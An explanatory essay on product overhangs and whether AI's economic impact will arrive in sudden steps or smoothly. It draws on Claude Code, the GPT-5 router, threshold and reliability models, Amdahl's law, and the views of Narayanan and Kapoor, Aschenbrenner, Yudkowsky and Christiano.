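# Product overhangs and whether AI's real-world impact arrives in steps or smoothly

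## What is a product overhang, and what would count as a step?

A product overhang exists when an AI model can already do something useful but no product yet lets people use it for that. If existing models have a lot of unused capability, one good product might bring it into use within weeks. But that capability will reach the economy gradually if people and institutions need years to adopt each product.

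The coding tool Claude Code is an example. Its creator, Boris Cherny, told the story to the journalist Casey Newton in 2026, in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. Cherny joined Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, in September 2024 and began learning its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. Coding products at the time ran inside programmers' editors and mostly completed lines that the programmer had begun. Cherny spent a couple of days building a cruder, text-only program that ran in the terminal. When he asked it what music he was listening to, the model wrote a short script, in a language he did not know, to open his music player. Cherny had added a harness, the software around a model (tools, memory, instructions, interface) that turns it into a working system. On the day he released a first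 version inside Anthropic, 20% of the company's engineers used it.

Cherny says the team already sensed a product overhang, meaning that the model was fully capable of something but "no one has built the product that lets the model do it". He thinks the same is true today. Station F's *I have not written a single line of code since November* (2026), an account of a talk he gave in March, has the same story, though both versions rely on Cherny's memory, and his company sells the product. He also told Newton that the model of the time was "not very good yet", and that early Claude Code ran for perhaps thirty seconds before going wrong, whereas his agents now run for five to twenty hours. So the overhang of late 2024 was probably real but fairly modest, and much of Claude Code's later improvement must have come from better models.

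People who doubt that AI's impact will be sudden accept that the gap exists. The analyst Benedict Evans argued in *The AI summer* (2024) that a language model by itself is not a product and becomes useful only once someone builds it into a tool or feature. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a leading proponent of the gradual view, complained the same year that OpenAI and Anthropic had concentrated on models and neglected products. In the passage, which the programmer Simon Willison reprinted, his example was that OpenAI took six months to release an iPhone app for ChatGPT.

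### Unused products and laboratory results

Latent capability is anything a model can already do that people are not yet using it for, whatever the reason. Product overhang is the part of latent capability that goes unused because there is no product for it.

Often a product exists but people don't use it. Deployment means making a capability available to users, whether or not they take it up, and adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use it. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor insist on this distinction in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and gave an example in September 2025. OpenAI had put "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, into ChatGPT almost a year earlier, yet fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI added a switch with GPT-5 that chose the model automatically. The case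 is hard to classify because a change to the product fixed what had looked like a failure of adoption, since anyone with access could already have picked a thinking model from a menu. A sensible test for such cases is whether an ordinary user could get the result today with a product on sale, at a tolerable price and without too much trouble. If so, the delay is an adoption lag, the time between a product's release and its effective use by a given person or firm.

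The opposite mistake is to count everything that a model has done under expert testing. Researchers may choose the prompts, allow many attempts and discard the failures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave the example of the bar exam, which a model can pass even though lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. He also distinguished capability from reliability. Suppose a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right nine times in ten. If the errors are independent, it finishes the whole job correctly about 35% of the time. A demonstration can show only a successful run, but people using a product also get the failed ones. Better software around the model (the harness) can sometimes catch the errors, in which case there was an overhang. There was none if only a better model would help. The test is to hold the model fixed,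 change the harness, and see whether ordinary users can now do the work.

### Where the overhang sits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new technique to a changed economy into stages, a scheme they adapted from the sociologist Everett Rogers. According to the summary in *The Effects of Technology and Innovation on Society* (2013), Rogers described diffusion as the communication of an innovation over time among the members of a social system. The examples and measures below come from Narayanan's slides.

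| Stage | What happens | Example | Where progress shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Developers turn capabilities into products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps its users |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
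| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change around the products | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises and people reorganise work around a technology, and it covers the last two rows. A product overhang is a gap between the first two, where invention has run ahead of innovation. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion begins when many law firms adopt the tool. There is an overhang if the model could support the tool but nobody has built it. Slow adoption of a tool already on the market is not an overhang, however much capability firms leave unused.

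Adoption and adaptation need separate rows because a firm can decide to use a tool and then get nothing out of it. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a preprint on AI in large companies, draws on Rogers for the point that most failures come after the decision, while the organisation is trying to put the technology to work. The stages also don't run strictly one way, because earlier stages need feedback from later ones, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains. Cherny says of Claude Code, for example, that Anthropic wanted its product to be for coding partly because that would help it build better coding models.

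### Two views of what happens next

On one view, a product that closes an overhang releases the stored capability all at once. Training the model, the slow and expensive part, is already over, and developers can ship the missing software to every user on the same day. Impact should therefore stay low until the product appears, then jump. Cherny, who supplies the concept, does not fully fit this view. He likens AI's spread to that of the tractor, on a "speed run", and says that companies have to change all their business processes, which takes time. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse, but fast diffusion can still be smooth.

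In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no threshold of capability will bring sudden impacts, and that economic effects will unfold over decades as firms train workers, reorganise and wait for laws and norms to catch up. They expect gradual impact even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they agree that developers can now deploy a new capability almost instantly. They allow one exception, which is that if AI systems came to improve themselves recursively, there might be "some discontinuities in impact", even with slower diffusion elsewhere.

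The quarrel, then, is about the stretch after deployment, and about whether anything worth measuring jumps there.

### A definition that data can contradict

A step is a rise in a measure well above its earlier trend, completed in a few months and not reversed. The trend makes this definition testable. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a measure substantially above what past progress would predict. It measures the size of the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In 2007, for example, computer chess ratings jumped by slightly more than five years' worth of progress. AI Impacts found that jumps of more than about ten years are rare, with around five verified examples across all technologies.

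For a quantity that grows by a steady percentage, the size is easy to work out:

years gained = ln(actual value ÷ value the trend predicted) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate)

A product launch that leaves some measure at twice its predicted value has gained one year of progress if the measure had been doubling every year, but more than seven years if it had been growing 10% a year. The gain also has to exceed the measure's normal fluctuations, because for something that grows 1% a year, a small statistical revision can look like a year of progress.

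AI Impacts sets aside measures that start from zero. Claude Code, for example, went from no users to some on its first day. The formula counts that as an infinite jump, but the same is true of every new product, so the result is uninformative. A better test is a broader quantity that people were already tracking, such as the use of AI coding tools of any kind, or the amount of working software that programmers finish. If a new product only draws users away from its rivals, the broader quantity will not change.

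Requiring the rise to last excludes fads. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Threads, Meta's text-based social network, which at first grew at least as fast as ChatGPT but, in their judgement, ended up as something of a dud.

### Why a fast exponential is not a step

A quantity that doubles every four months grows from 1 to 8 in a year and to 64 in two. The last four months add 32, more than half of the total rise, so on an ordinary chart the line looks almost flat and then seems to jump, even though the growth rate never changed. If the chart were redrawn six months later, the apparent jump would have moved to the new right-hand edge. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the same data form a straight line. A step would appear on that scale as a sudden upward shift, after which the line continues from its new height.

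Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that the major AI companies together raised their annualised revenue more than tenfold in about two years. A tenfold rise over two years could come from steady growth, with revenue doubling roughly every seven months, or from a step, with eighteen flat months followed by a tenfold rise in six. The start and end figures alone don't show which happened.

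Acceleration is harder to distinguish from a step. Suppose growth speeds up from one doubling a year to one every four months. After six months, the quantity is twice what the old trend would have given, just as it would be after a sudden doubling. Only later readings can distinguish the two, because after a step the quantity stays at roughly the same multiple of its old trend, while after an acceleration that multiple keeps growing. AI Impacts makes the same point about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Each advance would come only a little faster than the last, so the loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, but people living through it might find it hard to tell the difference.

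Logarithms can mislead in the other direction. On a chart that runs from 1 to 1,000, a sudden rise of 30% takes up only about 4% of the height, so a reader could easily miss it. In a measure that normally grows 2% a year, that rise would equal thirteen years of progress. Percentage shares need separate treatment because they cannot pass 100%. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, and the steep middle is part of the trend.

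### Which measure, and over how long

The same technology can look sudden or negligible depending on the measure. In Narayanan's slides, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it, for an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those figures are based on a survey that the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ran in August 2024. The levels will have changed since, but the measures still differ because they count different things. Counting users gives someone who asks one question a week the same weight as someone who works with AI all day. Revenue depends on prices and on a few heavy customers. Output depends on bottlenecks elsewhere in the process. Cherny told Fortune (2026) that once Claude Code had removed the bottleneck in writing code at Anthropic, review became the constraint, followed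 by maintainability and security. The amount of code written can therefore jump without a similar jump in finished software. Job counts are even harder to interpret, because Cherny expects some firms to need fewer engineers and others many more, and a national total would show only the difference.

The time window matters as much. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, a clear step over that span. A year later, by Narayanan and Kapoor's account, it had apparently reached only 200 million. They conclude that the early figure reflected curious people trying something new, and that two months is too short for users to have adapted their work. That is a fair objection to treating the launch as evidence of diffusion, but usage still rose in a step.

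Long gaps between measurements can also hide a step. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that the share of US employees who use AI at work doubled from 20% to 40% in two years. Those two readings are consistent with either a steady climb or a single jump in one spring. Yearly averages make even an instant jump look gradual. If a measure stands at 100 and jumps to 140 on 1 October, its averages for three successive years are 100, 110 and 140, which looks like a two-year climb. To catch a rise that takes a few months, the data have to be at least quarterly, begin well before the product's launch, and run for a year or so after it.

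## Why would a new product make impact jump?

People who expect a jump make four separate arguments. First, a company can switch on a capability for people who already use its service. Second, many users can have similar standards, so a small improvement satisfies most of them at once. Third, long jobs can fail until every step is reliable. Fourth, slow integration can leave most of the value of today's models unused until a better system arrives that needs less integration. Only the first argument strictly requires a product overhang. The others also apply when the models themselves improve, though a new harness could produce any of the same effects.

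### Switching on a capability for existing users

The clearest case is the router that OpenAI added to ChatGPT with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It automatically sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model.

Three days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published before-and-after figures, which Willison (2025) reprinted. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan, had risen from 7% to 24%. So the "under 1% of users" that Narayanan and Kapoor cite matches only the figure for free users.

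*GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* (Doug, Patel and colleagues, 2025) puts ChatGPT's free user base at more than 700 million and calls the router the real release. Six percentage points of 700 million is about 42 million people, or fewer if Altman's percentages cover only those active on the day. These people typed their questions as usual and a different model answered, so OpenAI did not have to find them, sign contracts with them or train them.

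It is harder to say how much of the rise the switcher caused. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5 gave free users access to one of OpenAI's reasoning models for the first time. If so, they gained access and a switcher on the same day, and nobody can separate the two effects. Plus subscribers are a better test because they could already choose a reasoning model, and the share of them using one more than tripled. But OpenAI was changing other things for them that week. In a rollout update that Willison (2025) also reprinted, the company promised to double their usage limits and make it easier to turn on thinking by hand. It also admitted the switcher had been broken for part of launch day.

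Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from the same episode. In AI as Normal Technology, they call the switcher a big deal for everyday users and count GPT-5 as a success, because they see it as a sign that AI companies are accepting the hard work of building products and fostering adoption. They take the year of neglect before the launch as evidence that deployment is different from diffusion.

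Both readings fit the facts. People ignored the capability for most of a year, then took it up within days once software made the choice for them. This is probably the best argument for sudden impact, because users don't have to decide to adopt a capability that a company makes the default. But the argument only covers changes a company can make without asking anyone, such as OpenAI changing which model answers a chat message. It doesn't extend to how a hospital keeps its records, which OpenAI can't change.

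The change did not last for most users, either. On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Reasoning models could take minutes to answer, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a Wired report, based on an unnamed source, that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. OpenAI said free and Go users preferred the standard chat. It kept the router for Plus and the more expensive Pro plan.

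Cost mattered too. Reasoning models use more computing power per answer, and Dataconomy (2025) reported that Altman had warned in August of "capacity trade-offs". Every use costs money, so a company that turns on an expensive feature for hundreds of millions of non-paying users may not be able to leave it on. The usual picture of an overhang omits this cost by treating the stored capability as free to release once the model exists.

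OpenAI kept adjusting the balance between speed and quality afterwards. The *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that in January it shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 because users preferred faster responses, and shortened it slightly again in February. By March, free users who wanted a reasoning model had to select "Thinking" from a menu, much as people had before GPT-5. In October, OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-6 that can start answering while it is still thinking, which may remove the wait that had put people off.

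The rise among free users doesn't meet the definition of a step, because OpenAI withdrew its cause after four months. The rise among Plus subscribers may have lasted, but Altman's figures cover only the first three days. They also count people who received an answer from a reasoning model, most of whom had not asked for one. The figures don't measure whether those answers were more useful to them or changed anything they did.

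### When many users have the same threshold

An adoption threshold is the level of quality or price at which a user finds a product worth using. Improvements that fall short of the threshold don't lead the user to adopt the product, but a small improvement that reaches it does. Whether a small improvement also makes adoption jump across a whole population depends on how similar people's thresholds are.

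Suppose that a product's quality rises from 48 to 52, and that people's thresholds for using it follow a bell curve with an average of 50. If the thresholds are tightly clustered, with a standard deviation of 2, the share of people using the product rises from 16% to 84%, so 68% adopt it. If they are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 20, the share rises from 46% to 54%, so only 8% adopt it.

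The spread also determines how long the rise takes. If quality improves by one point a month, the first population goes from 16% to 84% in four months, which would count as a step. The population with the wider spread needs forty months to cover the same range. In general, the time is twice the standard deviation divided by the speed of improvement:

months from 16% to 84% = 2 × standard deviation ÷ points gained per month

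A product that closes an overhang delivers its improvement on the day it launches, which removes the wait but doesn't change how much users vary. In the more varied population, a product that adds four points overnight still wins over only 8% of users. It would have to add forty points to win over 68%.

So the argument depends on thresholds being close together. They will be similar where everyone compares the product with the same rival at the same price, or where one regulator sets one standard, but they will differ where mistakes have much worse consequences for some people than for others. A student who wants a summary of an article may accept output that a lawyer who has to put her name to it would reject. That suggests sudden adoption within a narrow group doing similar work and slower adoption across the economy. The spread of thresholds is also hard to measure in advance, because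 people may not know their own until they try the product.

Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, derive a threshold from a worker's circumstances rather than assuming one. In their model, a worker divides limited time and attention among many tasks. AI performs a fixed mix of tasks, such as a lot of drafting and a little arithmetic, and the worker must spend time supervising it. The AI's capability, χ, is the amount it produces per unit of the worker's time.

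What matters on the worker's side is the value of a little more of each task, which economists call its shadow price. That can be quite different from how she spends her day. A consultant may spend most of her time writing and still gain most from help with data, because data is what holds up her projects. In this set-up the worker gains from using AI if an hour spent supervising it is worth more than an hour of her own work:

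χ × cos θ > ϱ

Here ϱ is the value of what she produces in an hour of working alone, and θ is the angle between the AI's mix of tasks and her shadow prices, both pictured as arrows. When the AI is good at exactly what she needs, θ is zero and cos θ is 1. When θ is 90 degrees, cos θ is zero and she has no use for the AI, however capable it is.

If χ is below ϱ, she rejects AI of every kind. When χ is 1% above ϱ, the condition holds for any mix of tasks within about 8 degrees of her needs. At 2% above ϱ the angle is about 11 degrees, and at double ϱ it is 60. The angle therefore grows fastest right at the threshold. Koren and colleagues offer this to explain why use can take off suddenly without hype, fixed costs or network effects (where a product becomes more useful as more people join).

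In this model, capability (χ) is output per hour of supervision. A harness that lets the same AI work for longer between checks therefore raises χ, so a new product could move a worker past the threshold without any change to the underlying AI.

But the model describes one worker in one job. How many workers adopt at the same moment depends on how many have needs that fall inside the newly opened angle, so a jump across many workers still requires an assumption much like that of similar thresholds. Koren and colleagues also leave out company policies, investment in complementary tools and conflicts between employer and employee, all of which could hold adoption back. They also find that each worker has two thresholds. She starts to use AI at the lower one and hands over everything only at the higher one. While the capability stays between the two, she does part of the work herself. The number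 of users could therefore jump while the share of work that AI does rises slowly.

### Long jobs that fail until every step works

In the ten-step job from the previous section, the chance of finishing is the chance of getting one step right raised to the tenth power, so small gains in reliability at each step compound quickly.

| Each step succeeds | A 10-step job succeeds | A 50-step job succeeds |
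|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A small improvement in the success rate on single steps, from 95% to 99%, turns a system that nearly always fails at a fifty-step job into one that succeeds more often than not. If customers pay only for finished jobs, or if a firm saves a salary only when nobody has to watch the process, most of the value arrives only once the system is highly reliable.

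A harness can produce such an improvement with no change to the model, which would be a product overhang in the full sense. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right, and a new product adds automatic checks that catch and repair four out of five errors. The success rate per step rises to 99%, and the success rate for the ten-step job rises from 60% to 90% on the day the product ships.

Without such a product, the arithmetic gives a smoother result than the table suggests. Suppose that better models halve the error rate per step at regular intervals. Raising a job's success rate from 10% to 90% then takes between four and five halvings, whether the job has ten steps or fifty. If errors halve every four months, this takes about a year and a half. Longer jobs become feasible later, but no more suddenly. Since the economy contains jobs of every length, they would become feasible one after another,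 which would smooth the total impact further.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the job, but often neither is true. A system that misunderstands the task will probably get many steps wrong together, and a system that notices a failed test can try again. If a person checks the work after every few steps, AI is useful long before it can finish the job alone, and its value rises gradually as the checks become less frequent. The chain argument is strongest for work whose intermediate results are hard to check.

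Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, find a sudden change at the level of whole firms. The three work at Google DeepMind, and their model is about how well the members of an organisation work together. Each worker, human or AI, has skills at particular tasks and a separate score for coordination. In their introductory example, a firm with m workers produces the following amount per worker:

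output per worker = L × e^(1.75m ÷ (1+m)) × (1+m)^(c − 1)

L is the firm's competence, and weakness in any essential task lowers it. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The last term contains c, the average coordination score. When c is below 1, this term shrinks as the firm grows, because people spend more time in meetings and information gets lost between them. The most productive number of workers is 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1, which is 6 when c is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. When c reaches 1, there is no limit on size, and in a large enough market the industry becomes one giant AI firm, so a smooth improvement in coordination ends in an abrupt change in the industry's structure.

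Employment can also change abruptly. Imas and colleagues set the lowest wage that people will accept equal to the cost of running one copy of the AI, then improve the AI in two scenarios. In the first, people and AI work in the same firm, and the AI gets better at the tasks. The number of human specialists falls continuously from 4.58 to zero. In the second, human teams compete against AI-only firms, and the AI gets better at coordination. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until the coordination score reaches about 0.85, and then all of them lose their jobs.

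According to the formula, a balanced team of six people produces 13.8 units per person. At a coordination score of 0.85, with task skills of 4, the best AI firm has about eleven copies, and each produces almost exactly the same amount. Because a person and a copy cost the same, even a slight further improvement in the AI makes every human team too expensive. The human teams all fail at once because they have the same skills, minimum wage and customers. Firms in a real industry differ in all three, so they would become too expensive at different times.

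The model also measures change against AI capability, not time. A vertical drop in the chart could take a decade if firms take that long to close and be replaced. Even the path that Imas and colleagues call gradual reaches zero after AI's task skills improve by only 10%, from 3 to 3.3, which could take a few months if AI improves quickly. They stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

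It also matters which capability is missing. Imas and colleagues think current AI systems are still poor at coordination, and cite research in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. They use this weakness to explain why rapid progress on other skills has brought so little economic change. On their account, the jump would come from an ability AI doesn't yet have. It would be a product overhang only if today's models could coordinate well inside a better harness, and the failure rates they cite offer little evidence of that.

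### How delay could make a later jump bigger

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) uses slow integration to argue for a jump, though it is usually an argument for gradual change. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecasts in the essay how AI will progress up to 2027 and beyond. Part of that progress comes from what he calls "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps such as a lack of tools, memory or time to think. As an example, he reports that GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real software engineering tasks, but solved 14% to 23% inside Devin, a coding harness.

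Aschenbrenner expected unhobbling to lead by 2027 to a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, learns its ways as a new employee would, uses the same software as its colleagues and completes projects that take a person weeks. Weaker models need "tons of schlep", meaning tedious work to change procedures and build infrastructure around them, but the drop-in worker would need much less. He thought it plausible that the schlep would take longer than the unhobbling. Firms would then still be struggling to integrate the weaker models when the drop-in worker arrived, and "the jump in economic value generated could be somewhat discontinuous", an effect he called a "sonic boom".

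Delays in integrating AI can merge several smaller gains into one large jump. Suppose four generations of AI arrive a year apart, and would be worth 10, 30, 60 and 100 a year to a firm that had fully integrated them. A firm that keeps up sees its annual gains rise by 10, 20, 30 and then 40. Another firm needs two years to integrate each of the first three generations, and abandons each attempt when the next generation arrives. It gains nothing for three years. If the fourth generation needs no integration, the firm's annual gain then jumps from zero to 100, the same level the first firm reached in four steps.

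This result holds only if unfinished integration is worthless, and it usually isn't. A firm that has organised its documents, written down its procedures and decided who may see which data can reuse that work with the next model. Firms also tend to get some value from a tool that only one department has adopted. Both make the earlier rises in impact larger and the final one smaller.

It also needs the drop-in worker to be as easy to install as its name suggests. OpenAI began rolling out a product of roughly this kind in September 2026. Its "dots" are agents that keep working between conversations, each with its own computer in the cloud. According to OpenAI, the user gives a dot a goal, connects the applications it needs and defines what it may do on its own. At launch, the Pro plan did not include access in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and large organisations got a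 beta version that was switched off by default. Connecting applications and setting permissions is a good part of what Aschenbrenner meant by schlep, and in a large company it involves people besides the one who wants the agent. Dots still need some of this work, though they may well need less than earlier products did.

Aschenbrenner uses "overhang" in a different sense. His "test-time compute overhang" is the idea that models would achieve far more if they could think productively for the equivalent of months instead of minutes. But he says that teaching them to do so requires a new kind of training. A capability that needs further training is not yet latent in the model, so most of this is expected progress and not a product overhang. The harness around GPT-4 in the SWE-bench example is closer to a product overhang, since developers could build it around the existing model.

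The researcher David Manheim objected that Aschenbrenner underestimates how long much of the economy will take to adopt such systems. Manheim expects drastic effects, with waves of bankruptcies among firms that adapt too slowly, but he thinks economic impact will lag behind capability because the assets of failed firms take time to change hands. He quotes the reply that most businesses don't matter here, as long as the AI companies use the drop-in workers themselves. That would be a jump in AI research rather than in the wider economy.

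Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, took the idea of barriers further in a 2021 exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected regulation and institutional resistance to keep AI out of most economic output until very late, so output would look fairly ordinary until AI became so powerful that the barriers no longer mattered. Christiano expected smoother change because, before anyone built an extremely capable system, people would have slightly weaker ones that were already very valuable, with strong reasons to use them. In 2018 he had made a testable version of this prediction, that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

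Yudkowsky describes much the same barriers as Narayanan and Kapoor. The disagreement is over what happens to those barriers when AI becomes far more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor hold in *AI as Normal Technology* that improvements in capability won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. Aschenbrenner thinks that a sufficiently capable AI worker would avoid many of them by fitting into the organisation as it is, and Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently powerful AI would not need to fit in at all. A few years of unremarkable economic figures would be consistent with all three positions. If very powerful AI then arrived, those figures would count mainly against Christiano's position.

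## Why would adoption and institutions smooth the jump?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that after a product launches, people and organisations still have a lot to do before it changes much, and that each part of that work can only go so fast. In AI as Normal Technology, they write that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. If they are right, a better model may reach the market sooner, but after launch its effects will take about as long to appear as the last model's did.

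Narayanan's slides list speed limits for every stage. Researchers cluster around the same few ideas, and developers struggle to make a capability reliable enough for a product. Both limits delay the launch, so they no longer matter once a product has closed an overhang. The limits that could smooth a jump come later, during adoption and adaptation.

### The speed limits after a launch

Users have to find out what a product can do, and that changes with each new model. Cherny told Platformer that he has to recalibrate every month because models advance so fast. He had been using Cowork, another Anthropic product, to book travel, and it usually worked okay. Then it booked eight flights and five hotels with only one mistake, a room that cost about $5,000 a night. He now uses it to book all his trips. Someone who had given up on an earlier version would have had no particular reason to look again.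 Cherny changed his habits after one good result, so learning doesn't have to take long for any single task. But most jobs involve many tasks, and people tend to test them one at a time.

Workflows are harder to change because several people share them. *The Semi-Executable Stack* (2026), a paper on software engineering with AI agents, describes how teams often add a promising tool to their work without settling who owns the output, how to handle exceptions or who signs off, which causes confusion. Cherny makes a similar point, citing a 1990 Harvard Business Review article about firms adopting computers. As he remembers it, the firms that gained had thrown out their filing cabinets and put a computer at the centre of everything, while the others went on writing by hand and kept a computer in the corner for one job.

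The need for permission adds another delay in larger organisations. In *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026), a study of designers' workplaces, big firms required leadership approval, a budget, a security review and agreement with clients before designers could use AI tools. Some clients banned AI outright. Interviewees in *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) described governance processes that move far more slowly than AI development. *The Deployment Wall*, a preprint, argues that because the best models are now widely available, differences in what firms get out of them must come from differences in "absorptive capacity", an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge. This claim is too strong, since firms also differ in how much of their work suits AI, but absorptive capacity does explain why two similar firms could get different results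 from the same model.

Law and liability are the limits that better models affect least. A doctor who follows a chatbot's bad advice is still liable for the harm, however accurate the chatbot usually is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Their most extreme example of institutional delay comes from outside AI. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

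Slow adoption can also delay the next product. Second Thoughts, software developer Steve Newman's newsletter, compares Waymo's self-driving cars, which have been in development for about twenty years, with AlphaZero, a program that outplayed every human at chess after practicing against itself for three hours. Self-driving cars have to learn on real roads, and safety limits how much each round of testing can expand on the last. If most valuable work is more like driving than chess, developers can't build up much unused capability in the lab, and product overhangs will stay small. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It attributes Waymo's twenty years to the amount of data today's AI needs, and argues that future systems may need much less.

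### Deployment is not diffusion

A company can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but say that it only measures access. They want to know how many people use the capability, for how long and for what. Suppose a company gives 500 million people a new feature, and in a typical week a tenth of them use it for six minutes each. That comes to 5 million hours, the same as 125,000 people working a forty-hour week. The hours of use are a much better guide to any economic effect than the number of people with access.

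Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize a popular chart that compares ChatGPT's rise to 100 million users with the early growth of other services. They object to its two-month time span and to the comparisons. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter are of little use until your friends join, so they start slowly. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix began with a limited catalogue and charged a subscription.

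The criticism of the chart's comparisons is weaker than the criticism of its time span, because it partly explains why ChatGPT spread so fast without showing that the speed wasn't real. A tool that is useful to its first user faces one fewer barrier than a social network. One reader, commenting on AI as Normal Technology, accepted most of the objections to the chart but still thought that Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated diffusion, because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of almost any earlier companies. Revenue is better evidence than sign-ups, since people are less likely to keep paying for something they tried once out of curiosity.

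### Decide, execute, deliver

In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor applied their argument to software engineering, the profession where AI has advanced furthest. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) divides knowledge work into three layers: deciding what to make, making it, and delivering it, which includes testing, integrating, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. People often switch between the layers. AI has compressed the middle layer and left the other two largely unchanged.

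Suppose a project takes ten days, of which three go on writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, those three days shrink to 0.3 and the project takes 7.3 days, so the team works 1.37 times as fast. If AI makes the coding instant, the project still takes seven days, and the team works 1.43 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

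Here p is the share of the total time that the accelerated part used to take, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper which found that studies' estimates of the share of their time developers spend coding range from 9% to 61%. The table includes both figures.

| Share of time accelerated | That part becomes ten times faster | That part becomes instant |
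|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 61% | 2.22 | 2.56 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |

If coding makes up 30% of the work, going from ten times faster to instant coding adds only about 4% to total speed. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that even perfect coding agents would now change little. But the formula limits the size of a jump, not how quickly it happens. If every team got the tenfold speed-up on the same day and used it well, output would rise 37% that day. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for a smooth rise therefore still depends on limits to how fast people learn and how fast workflows and organisations change.

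They support the account with a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more releases. If the extra lines mean that coding became eight times faster, the formula gives the observed 30% if coding took about 26% of developers' time before agents, which is well within the published range. This is only a rough check, because agents may write longer code for the same job and releases may have become bigger.

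It matters more whether the accelerated share stays small. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when AI can take over a decision, that decision stops giving anyone an advantage and people move on to harder ones, so the first layer never gets thinner. They expect the last layer to survive because someone has to be accountable. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who supervises a machine that does the heavy lifting.

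The Industrial Revolution gives some reason to doubt this. Machines for spinning thread made weaving the bottleneck, and weavers' wages rose. But the bottleneck lasted only until power looms took over weaving too, and hand-loom weavers' wages then collapsed (IMF, 2025).

The formula also poses a problem for the gradual view. If the accelerated share of the work takes no time, raising that share from 30% to 60% increases total speed from 1.43 to 2.5 times the original, while raising it from 90% to 99% increases total speed from 10 to 100 times. Progress would look modest while people still did a sizeable part of the work, then become enormous as the last human parts disappeared, which is close to the pattern Yudkowsky expected. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends on people continuing to do those last parts, and they give two reasons to expect this. First, today's AI is too unreliable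 for people to ship important code that nobody understands, though better models could change that. Second, societies can choose to keep people accountable through law and shared norms even if AI becomes reliable, which makes their forecast partly a recommendation.

### Factories, tractors and computers

The standard historical example is the electrification of American factories. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half (David 1990, *The Dynamo and the Computer*). That was slow by the standards of software, though Devine (1983) calls the switch from steam to electricity perhaps the most rapid and complete transition in energy use.

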